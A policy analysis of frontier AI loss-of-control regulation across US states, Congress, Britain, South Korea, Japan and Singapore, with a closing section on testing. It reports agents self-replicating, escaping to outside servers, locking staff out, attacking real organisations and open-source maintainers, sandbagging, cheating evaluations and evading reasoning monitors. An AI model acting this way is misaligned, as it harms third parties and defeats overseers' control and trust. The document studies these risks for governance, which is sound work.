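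| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same subjects | Same wording as California |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

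*New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the frameworks that California and New York require as identical. Both must cover the same ten subjects, but New York requires them to do so "in detail", so a regulator there could reject a two-line paragraph on internal use that might satisfy California. But New York's findings mention catastrophic risks without California's examples, so they do not name loss of control.

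New York also created a stronger regulator than California, whose Office of Emergency Services mostly receives and reviews documents. An office within New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law at the developers' expense. It can write rules to implement the law and may consider further reporting requirements. Large developers must file a disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in the state.

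The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. This is the law's main innovation, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in California or New York. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require this to be done on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

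In the San Diego case, an auditor could find that managers had ignored the promise to suspend tests, which the attorney general might never learn under SB 53 alone. But the auditor checks compliance with the law and the company's own framework, so has no minimum standard of control to apply. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law, which requires companies to disclose their risks and leaves investors to judge them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people who live near a power grid cannot avoid the risk from a model that attacks it as easily as an investor can sell a risky share.

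### What NIST's guidance leaves out

All three states require developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards. NIST, whose guidance is voluntary, is an obvious source in the United States. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) but does not define loss of control. In the nearest passage, NIST advises organisations to have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems that do not perform as intended, and to assign responsibility for doing so. It also advises them to safely stop development and deployment where catastrophic risks are present, but sets no numerical threshold for what is catastrophic.

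This advice would have helped the distributor, which needed a way to cut off its agent. It would have helped the San Diego company less, because staff cannot deactivate a copy they do not know about.

NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) adds a list of 12 risks. The list includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and a category on how people and AI interact, which covers excessive reliance on AI, but it has no category for loss of control. NIST limited the profile to risks for which it saw existing evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. This choice was reasonable in 2024 but has been much harder to defend since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. A further draft guide, from January 2025, covers only misuse.

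President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included "the evasion of human control or oversight" in its definition of potentially dangerous models and set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws use the same figure.

In June 2025, the Commerce Department gave NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation its current name and directed it to focus on demonstrable risks to national security, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

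Some of the Center's tests are still relevant to control. For its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), the Center tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as those built on the American models tested. A hijacked agent has escaped its user's control, but the attacker now directs it. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether a model would resist a shutdown when nobody is attacking it.

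### A Senate bill with no minimum harm

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that takes almost the opposite approach. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is a proposal and imposes no duties. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" by an AI system's behaviour, and any of the following is enough:

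- acting against its instructions or programming
- departing from rules that its designers or operators have set
- changing operating rules or safety limits without authorisation
- operating beyond its intended scope
- pursuing goals other than the intended ones
- subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- behaving unpredictably in some other way "so as to be harmful to humanity"

Harm appears only in the last item. The copied model and the cold-store agent qualify easily, but so does the airline chatbot that offered a discount against company policy. Deceiving designers or operators is a separate category, called "scheming behavior".

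The bill's broad definition of a loss-of-control scenario would cause less trouble than it seems to, because the Department of Energy would use it for testing. The department would test systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and collect data on how likely such scenarios are. Testers have good reason to record small deviations, since these may show how a larger failure begins. The bill would need a narrower definition if it punished companies for these scenarios.

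Developers would have to take part in the tests and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who refused, or who deployed a system without complying, would be fined at least $1 million a day, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. But a developer that cooperated could release its model even after a bad result, because the ban applies only to those that don't take part. The department would use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress, and these might include licences.

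The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The voluntary White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence". The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it.

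Like Illinois's law, the accord relies on outside auditors, but the two differ in what happens when an auditor finds a problem. In Illinois, the developer must publish the auditor's report, and the attorney general can sue if the developer broke its framework. A company that breaks the accord risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure. That displeasure may be a serious threat to a company that depends on federal contracts or export licences, but the public cannot rely on it because a president can choose to overlook a breach.

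### The fight over preemption

Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute that overrides it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. By that November, Republican lawmakers were looking for another way to block enforcement of state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

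Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an executive order cannot repeal SB 53, but the government can win individual lawsuits, and the threat of losing money may discourage other states from legislating.

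White House pressure stopped a bill in Utah without a lawsuit. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, proposed the bill with the same thresholds for computation and revenue as California's law. The White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate's majority leader, and it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

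*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reported in June on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would preempt state laws for three years. State lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. In July, the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. One definition in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) weighs a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. The state definitions do not weigh benefits against risk, so a very useful model might justify more danger under the federal definition.

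The July version would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. Whether Illinois's audit requirement counts as "new" is open to dispute, because the state enacted it before the bill was introduced but the audits begin only in 2028.

On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The full text had not been published by the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A floor would probably protect Illinois's audit requirement if the federal law had none. It would be harder to apply if, for example, the federal law required audits every two years by government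 inspectors and Illinois required them every year by private firms, because someone would have to decide which law was more protective.

The November 2026 elections make a federal floor more likely. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and take control in January. The White House could still veto a bill that leaves strong state laws in place.

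The industry argues that companies need one national set of rules. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general. The argument for a single set of rules is weaker for catastrophic risk, where the three states share a definition and both thresholds. They still differ on audits, penalties and filings, so a company must deal with three regulators, but it can reuse much of its safety work.

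*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This is sensible, because an escaped model would not stay within one state. But he objects to freezing state law for three years, which he calls "a lifetime in AI". A freeze combined with a weak federal law would leave the country with less protection against loss of control than California has now.

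### The case for numbers, and against them

A developer can tell whether SB 53's main duties will apply by counting the operations in a planned training run and checking last year's revenue. A small software firm whose chatbot sometimes ignores instructions can be sure that they will not. The Senate bill's definition sets no minimum level of harm. If a law penalized every system that exceeds its intended scope, companies would spend most of their effort on trivial faults, and regulators would receive so many reports that they might miss the serious ones.

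Using the same measure for different dangers also lets a developer compare them. The developer can ask whether a model that helps terrorists and a model that escapes could each foreseeably kill more than 50 people, then assign its best engineers to the more likely danger.

This certainty applies to the figures that decide who is covered, but much less to the figures for casualties and damage, which concern harm that has not happened yet and has to be estimated. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 2,000 chance that its model will escape and cause $5 billion of damage. The damage is far above the threshold, but the law doesn't specify how likely a risk must be before it is "material". Two honest experts could also disagree tenfold about the estimate.

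A more serious objection is that damage is a poor measure of how much control a company has left. Suppose the San Diego company loses track of a copied model once in January, twice in February and five times in March, and each copy turns out to be harmless. The company is clearly losing control of its models, yet the total damage is zero. A faulty agent in another company's warehouse might destroy $1.1 billion of stock in one afternoon while a worker is unable to reach the switch. The first company probably needs a regulator's attention sooner.

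Supporters can fairly reply that SB 53 covers foreseeable harm, so a careful developer would treat the lost copies as a warning. But a less careful one could argue that copies which had done nothing eight times were unlikely to cause $1 billion of damage the ninth time, and the statute contains no measure of control that a regulator could use to rebut this.

States could solve this while keeping their computation and revenue thresholds, so that small companies stay exempt. They could ask every large developer how many copies of its most capable models are running, how many it has failed to account for in the past year, and how long it would take to stop them all. New York may not need another statute to do this, since its new office can consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency once the law takes effect in January.

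## Britain, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and other countries

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, but a model that escapes from a laboratory in California could still shut down a hospital in Nairobi or Zurich. Governments in these countries must therefore decide how to handle a risk that foreign companies create, and few have written binding rules about it. Britain tests models but cannot compel developers to cooperate, South Korea has binding duties that do not mention loss of control, and Japan and Singapore rely mainly on guidance.

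### A study of twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) compares the rules of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Kenya, Peru, Japan and Britain. It defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction where, according to published estimates, no locally based company has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. France and Canada qualify because the models of Mistral and Cohere fall below that threshold.

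The researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They recorded every provision in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a full search found no provision in an area, they recorded that there was none. They counted a document only if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or responded to risks specific to such models.

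Provisions on loss of control or help with CBRN weapons met this last condition automatically. Schwab and colleagues chose these two risks because they consider both inherent in advanced general-purpose abilities and absent from narrow AI. Their claim about narrow AI is doubtful, since a specialised program for designing proteins might help someone make a pathogen, and a trading program can lose a fortune before anyone stops it. But because the researchers looked for these risks before applying their general test, they would not have missed a broad AI law with a single clause on shutdown. The small number of provisions they found is therefore stronger evidence that such provisions are rare.

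Their definition of loss of control covers systems that people cannot reliably control, correct, interrupt or shut down, and systems that resist or get around oversight. It also covers systems that "recursively self-improve", whereas the EU's code treats self-improvement only as a possible source of the risk.

The study found 382 provisions in 101 documents, only 22 percent of them binding. Among the provisions on risk assessment, 11 concern loss of control and 11 concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, compared with 21 each for fundamental rights and cyber risks. The EU wrote all five loss-of-control provisions that apply before a model's release. Another four make a public authority responsible for assessing the risk, usually by observing the model from outside after release.

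These totals count provisions, and one jurisdiction can have several. Schwab and colleagues link at least six of the twenty jurisdictions to one or both risks: the EU, the United Arab Emirates, Australia, India, Singapore and Taiwan. Britain is probably a seventh, since it names more kinds of risk than any other jurisdiction outside the EU. The EU's rules bind France and Germany, which haven't written their own.

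The few documents that prohibit something related to loss of control differ widely in wording. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions. The EU's code commits a company not to proceed if the company finds the risk unacceptable. The Australian state of New South Wales comes closest to wording an engineer could test. It asks whether a system resists shutdown or shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. Its framework is mandatory for state agencies but places no duty on the companies that build the models.

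Only four of the 136 provisions on testing call for a test of whether people can stop or override a system. Three are in the New South Wales framework and one is in India's guidelines.

Schwab and colleagues left out defence and national security, where a government might well keep its plans for an escaped model. They recorded what documents require, which may differ from what companies and officials do. Their categories come partly from EU law, which partly explains the EU's strong showing. They used AI-assisted translation, checked by experts, for texts in Korean and three other languages, so their conclusions about South Korea could contain errors.

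### Britain's institute without powers

Britain has many documents on AI but no statute on frontier models. Schwab and colleagues found 44 relevant provisions in Britain, 12 of them binding. All 12 are in laws on online safety and on crime and policing, and none imposes a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

The British government relies instead on its AI Security Institute, which tests major models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers (Geo News, 2026). The institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story on WSOC-TV's site.

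Britain may therefore know more about a new model than most governments, but it has little power to act on that knowledge. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that British regulators cannot test a model before its release or block the release if the risk is unacceptable. Existing laws apply mainly once somebody uses the system, and they put responsibility on the user. If the agent that locked staff out of the cold stores had been running in Leeds, responsibility would fall first on the distributor, although the fault might lie in a model the distributor could not inspect.

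The committee wants a single AI regulator and a new law. Its September 2026 report treats risks that spread beyond human control as a human rights concern and cites that summer's OpenAI incident as evidence, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. An Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is also before Parliament. It is a private member's bill, meaning a member introduced it without the government, and few such bills become law unless ministers support them.

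### Ten gaps

The most detailed criticism came two months later from MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Their *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The committee had opened its inquiry only on 13 October, with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

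The right-hand column shows how each gap bears on loss of control. It uses an invented case in which the model that copied itself to an outside server escaped from a company in Manchester.

| Gap in British safeguards | What it could mean in Manchester |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Officials have no standard for deciding whether two days outside the company is serious |
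| No statutory power to get access to models | The company can refuse to let the institute examine the model |
| No independent verification of safety claims | The public has only the company's word that no other copies exist |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | No specific rule sets how secure the test machine had to be |
| No safety evidence required before release | The company can launch the model without showing that it has fixed the fault |
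| No mandatory incident reporting | The company may keep the escape to itself |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | The government can ask the company to wait but cannot order it to |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | The company can publish the weights, after which nobody can recall them |
| Inadequate liability and redress | The owner of the outside server may struggle to recover the cost of cleaning it up |
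| Weak protection for whistleblowers | An engineer who reports the escape may risk her career |

MPs put definitions first, and closing several of the other gaps depends on them. A regulator that can stop a model needs to know when to do so, and an independent evaluator needs to know what result counts as a failure. Developers told the inquiry they would not release unsafe models. But they apply different thresholds and judge their own systems against them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

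The committee proposes separating three jobs. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept. The AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence. A new regulator would enforce the limits, with powers to require independent checks, pause high-risk training and tests, prohibit deployment and suspend services. The committee also wants companies and the public to know what evidence ministers used to set a limit and how to challenge it.

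The model Heron, which copied itself out of its developer's defences in 30 percent of attempts, shows why the first two jobs are different. The institute could repeat the test and confirm the figure. Whether 30 percent is too high is a judgement about how much danger the public should bear for a useful product, and technical experts have no special right to make it. The EU's code initially leaves that judgement to the company, while California's legislature wrote its figures into a statute. Under the British proposal, a minister could presumably revise a limit faster than a legislature can amend a law. That helps when models improve every few months, but it also means a minister who wanted to attract an AI company could quickly loosen the limit.

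There is also a case for keeping the institute separate from the regulator. Developers now show the institute unreleased models voluntarily, and they might share less with testers who could ban the product. The new power to demand access would only partly solve this problem, because testers get more help when a company's engineers explain where to look than when it hands over only what the law requires.

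### The government's position

The select committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers usually reply to select committees within two months, which would be by mid-January 2027. According to Geo News, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters before the committee reported that Britain would consider regulating advanced models if the current system proved insufficient. He did not say what would count as insufficient.

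When Prime Minister Andy Burnham discussed the subject with senior MPs on 30 November, he read from a letter by the AI Security Institute about AI companies that use their models to build the next generation. The institute warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but called itself "highly uncertain" about this, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

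Burnham also revealed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions. As far as anyone has established, this was misuse. It is a reason to improve defences against hackers, but it provides little evidence about whether developers can control their own models.

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails that Burnham wants other countries to accept. The first is that AI does what people want and "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". This is broader than preventing loss of control, because it also covers minor faults such as the airline chatbot's discount. It includes noticing that something is wrong, which the staff in Manchester failed to do for two days.

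Britain will lead the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. At home, he announced a cabinet committee and asked companies to be open about risks and work with the institute, but these steps do not by themselves fill any of the ten gaps. MPs on the business committee also support international talks but insist that the talks must not delay British safeguards. This is reasonable, because an international agreement needs the consent of governments that disagree about whether guardrails are necessary, while a bill needs a majority in one parliament.

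### South Korea's threshold

Apart from the EU, South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the study whose own legislation has imposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. Its AI Basic Act of 2025, which Schwab and colleagues call the Framework Act, requires companies to assess and manage risks. A 2026 decree defines the most advanced models as those that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, have state-of-the-art performance and have a sufficiently severe potential impact.

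South Korea's compute threshold is the same as California's. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but falls outside South Korea's class, however dangerous it is. The other two conditions narrow the class further. A large model may no longer count as state of the art once a newer generation overtakes it, even though it can still copy itself as well as before.

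The threshold also affects who has to comply. Schwab and colleagues included South Korea in their sample because, on published estimates, no company there had trained a model above 10²⁶ operations by July 2026. The decree's computation condition would have excluded every Korean model at that time. The law's strictest class was relevant mainly to foreign developers, which are harder for a Korean regulator to inspect than a company in Seoul.

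Neither the Act nor the decree appears to name loss of control. According to Schwab and colleagues, the Act names no catastrophic risk. Its duties refer to risks in general and to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. A regulator could apply one of these duties to an escaped model, for example by arguing that the model was able to attack the power grid. But if the developer replied that the escaped copy was harmless, no clause would let the regulator treat the escape itself as the problem. California's law also depends on foreseeable damage, but it lists evasion of control as one way a catastrophe could happen.

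It is less clear whether South Korea requires developers to test their models. Schwab and colleagues state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty of this kind on model developers, but in their detailed results they count Article 30 of the Korean Act as one. In the summer of 2026, officials were still consulting on a further notice for operators of high-performance AI. They could use that notice to add both a testing requirement and the words "loss of control".

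### Japan and Singapore

Japan passed a law in 2025 to promote AI research and use, but it sets no penalties for developers that ignore safety risks. Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese provision on general-purpose models. Japan's AI institute publishes guidance on evaluating AI safety but has no enforcement powers.

The state has more influence as a customer. Its 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires suppliers to complete check sheets on testing. Officials verify a system before it goes into use and again after a major update to the model. The second check is useful for control because an agent that stopped on command before an update may not do so afterward. But the guideline covers only what companies sell to the government, so it doesn't apply to a model still in a developer's laboratory.

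Even so, Japanese companies face more pressure to comply than the legal form suggests. One expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". A domestic supplier that hopes for future government contracts has good reason to comply, much more than an American developer with no Japanese government customers does.

Singapore's government publishes methods and tools and leaves companies to apply them. Its voluntary AI Verify framework lists specific technical attacks for testers to try. It also contains the only provision outside the EU that calls for assessing CBRN risk before a model is released. The same study records no equivalent for loss of control in Singapore, although the Singapore Consensus, an international consensus on safety research, includes the risk.

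Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, issued in January 2026, is more relevant to everyday failures. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before using it, and to decide when a person must approve its actions. Both measures would have helped the retailer whose agent deleted the customer database, since an agent that is clearing out old files does not need permission to delete live ones. The advice is for organisations that use agents, and they can do little about a model that escapes from its developer.

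The government has also promised to test frontier models itself, which Schwab and colleagues call the only firm commitment in Singapore's material on testing. It will need developers' cooperation to test models before release, as Britain does.

| Country | Is loss of control named? | Is there a duty on developers? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes, by the AI Security Institute and parliamentary committees, but no frontier AI statute exists | No; a bill is only a committee's recommendation | The institute, if the developer agrees |
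| South Korea | No; the Act refers to wider risks, such as those to infrastructure and health | Yes, binding duties to assess and manage risks | Mainly the developer; the AI institute cannot enforce anything |
| Japan | Not in any binding rule | No general duty; suppliers to the government must meet testing requirements | The supplier and the government body that buys the system |
| Singapore | Not in its rules on risk assessment; separate voluntary guidance covers control over agents | No | The company, with published tools; the government plans tests of its own |

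### Should a small country write its own definition?

Suppose a country of one million people is drafting an AI law. It has no frontier developer, and its ministry employs three people who understand how a model is trained. The country has strong reasons to copy another country's definition. Companies already have procedures for the EU's code and California's statute, and a third definition would give their lawyers more work without making any model safer. The country's market is also so small that a large developer could stop selling there with little loss if it found the new rules too troublesome.

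Switzerland is the nearest example in the study. Experts who reviewed its entry say it lacks its own rules partly because it relies on the EU's AI Act, which also binds foreign companies that sell in Europe. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, argues that middle powers can do little to constrain frontier development and should concentrate on how people in their own countries use AI.

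How much a foreign rule protects a small country depends on what the rule requires. If the EU's code leads a developer to make a model less likely to copy itself, customers everywhere benefit, because training a separate, less safe version for other markets would make no sense. Information about the model is not shared as widely, because the developer sends its Model Report to the AI Office in Brussels, and a ministry elsewhere has no right to see it. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic where the incidents of summer 2026 had affected the EU, but it had no duty to find out whether they had affected anyone else.

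The damage occurs wherever the model is running, and a threshold that suits a large, rich state may exclude a national emergency in a small country. Suppose an agent locks hospitals in a country of one million people out of their computers, seriously injuring 30 people and destroying $300 million of property. Both figures are below the thresholds in California's law. Yet the loss is $300 per inhabitant, while the law's $1 billion threshold is about $26 for each of California's roughly 39 million people.

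The country could solve this problem by adopting the definition in the EU's code and setting its own level of damage, but it would still need someone with the authority to act. It could require hospitals and power companies to keep a way of disconnecting any AI agent, and refuse to buy systems whose suppliers won't share their test results. Both measures apply to organisations within its own borders, so they would work even if the developer never responded to the ministry.

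Adopting a whole foreign law is harder. At hearings on Chile's AI bill, universities, businesses and civil society groups opposed a version closely modelled on the EU's AI Act, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill. Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have also drafted bills that would put binding duties on developers, but none had passed by the end of July.

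## How loss-of-control risk is tested

A country that adopts another's definition of loss of control still has to find out whether a particular model meets it. Even the European Commission hired METR and other specialists to help its regulators recognise signs of models evading human oversight, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026).

Testers can check whether a model is able to escape control, whether it tends to try, and whether the safeguards and people around it would stop it. METR examined all three for its Frontier Risk Report, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It judged it plausible that agents used within such companies were both able and motivated to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge (METR's *Progress Report* (2026)).

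The table applies the three kinds of test to Heron, the invented model from Lyon.

| Question | Test | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is Heron able to escape? | Testers tell it to copy itself across a practice network and count the steps it completes | Whether it held back, or would succeed with more time |
| Does it tend to try? | Testers give it an ordinary task and an opportunity to break a rule | How it behaves in situations the testers did not think of |
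| Would anyone stop it? | Testers have it try to get a forbidden change past the company's monitors, and staff practise shutting it down | Whether the same safeguards would stop a more capable model |

### The steps of self-replication

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures self-replication with RepliBench, a benchmark that divides the process into steps. A model has to obtain money and computing power, acquire its own parameters, install itself on another computer and keep access to it. Testing the steps separately is safer than letting a model attempt the whole sequence, and it shows which steps the model still cannot do.

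AISI introduced RepliBench, a benchmark of 86 tasks in 20 families, in April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the families, and in nine of them on the hardest versions of the tasks. A model that runs in thousands of copies would get many more than ten attempts.

In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were still strongest at the early steps of replication, obtaining computing power and money, but they struggled to install themselves on new computers and stay there. AISI warns that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to without being told.

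A low score doesn't prove inability either. AISI found in 2026 that agents' measured capability changes when testers let the agents use more computing power. A company that wanted a reassuring result could therefore get one by stopping its tests early. A model may also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and AISI has tried ten methods of detecting this. High scores can mislead too, because AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

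Results also go out of date quickly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40 percent of the time in 2025, up from less than 5 percent in late 2023.

### What agents did without being told

AISI learned a lot about propensity by accident. In July 2026, it was using seven models in 122 runs to compare two simulated networks on which agents solve cybersecurity challenges. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems.

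According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs acted against real people and organisations on the live internet, 19 times in all. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused. The institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm.

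No agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI had named the networks the agents could attack but, as OpenAI points out, had not told them how they could use the internet.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". This fairly assigns responsibility to the institute, but the set-up does not fully explain the agents' behaviour. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended.

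Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run out of 35. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

AISI has since tested for this behaviour in simulations that cannot affect real people. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports attacks in 29.2 percent of Astra's runs and 6.3 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

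OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. The company simulated coding tasks from its internal work and counted how often each model's behaviour raised a serious warning. Astra raised 34 warnings in 54,218 tasks and Sol raised 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

Both results may be right. An ordinary coding task rarely gives an agent a reason to attack anyone, but a hard cybersecurity challenge does, especially with the safeguards switched off. A regulator that asked only which model misbehaves less often would get a different answer from each test, so a rule on propensity has to specify the situations in which the developer must measure it.

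### Whether oversight holds

The direct way to test a safeguard is to have a model try to defeat it. AISI has a team that tests the monitors AI companies use internally this way. OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, and concluded that models of this class could do so under such conditions (OpenAI's *Safety overview*). The company stresses that its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors. The purpose of such tests is to show what the monitors would miss if a model tried to evade them without being told to.

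Tests also have to cover how people respond. AISI's staff responded within minutes to the alert on 28 July, but the agents' unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. An exercise that started with the alert would have rated the institute's response as excellent and missed the delay of about three days since the first unsanctioned action.

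Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about defence, proposes a more demanding exercise. Operators would withdraw authority from an AI system and any agents it had delegated work to, use independent records to confirm that everything had stopped, and then have to continue essential functions without the AI. A pension office that cannot pay anyone without its AI systems would fail the last part, and no test of a model alone would reveal that problem.

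*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, even in safety evaluations, so their staff may struggle to check the oversight itself. For example, after its models had reached real systems in four misconfigured tests, Anthropic looked for further incidents by having Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. Anthropic reports that this search found the four incidents again and no others as severe. Finding the known incidents again is some evidence that the method works, but four cases are a small test of a review this large.

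### Concordia's Risk Index

Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which compares models from 15 developers in four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The platform's Risk Index combines what a model can do in an area with how safely it behaves there, so a model can get a worse score by becoming more capable even if its behaviour stays the same.

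In the platform's first results, from 2025, the "cumulative maximum" of the index rose more for loss of control than for any other area. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports one-year increases of 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biological risks, 31 percent for cyber offence and 17 percent for chemical risks.

A cumulative maximum is the highest score any model has reached so far, so one high-scoring model raises it permanently, even if every later model scores lower. The 50 percent increase therefore describes the worst model available rather than the typical one. This is useful to know because anyone looking for a dangerous model would choose the worst one. In the same year, the GPT and Claude families had consistently low scores in all four areas.

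Those low scores are only limited reassurance, because newer models from the same two companies took unsanctioned actions in AISI's runs a year later. The index may still have been right about the older models, but the companies' good benchmark records did not carry over to their next models when these worked as agents on long, difficult tasks.

Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, found that misuse safeguards were improving but loss-of-control safety was stagnating. This may be partly because misuse is easier to work on. A developer can collect thousands of dangerous requests and train a model to refuse them, but it has no comparable list of everything an agent might do without being asked.

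The 12 August update reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched version 2.0 of its platform on 19 July, between the two reports, so changes in the tests or the scale may account for part of the increase. Growing capabilities alone can also push the index up steeply while safety stagnates.

CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, invited Chinese companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July 2026, and would then issue certificates and publish the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company that expected a bad result could presumably choose not to register.

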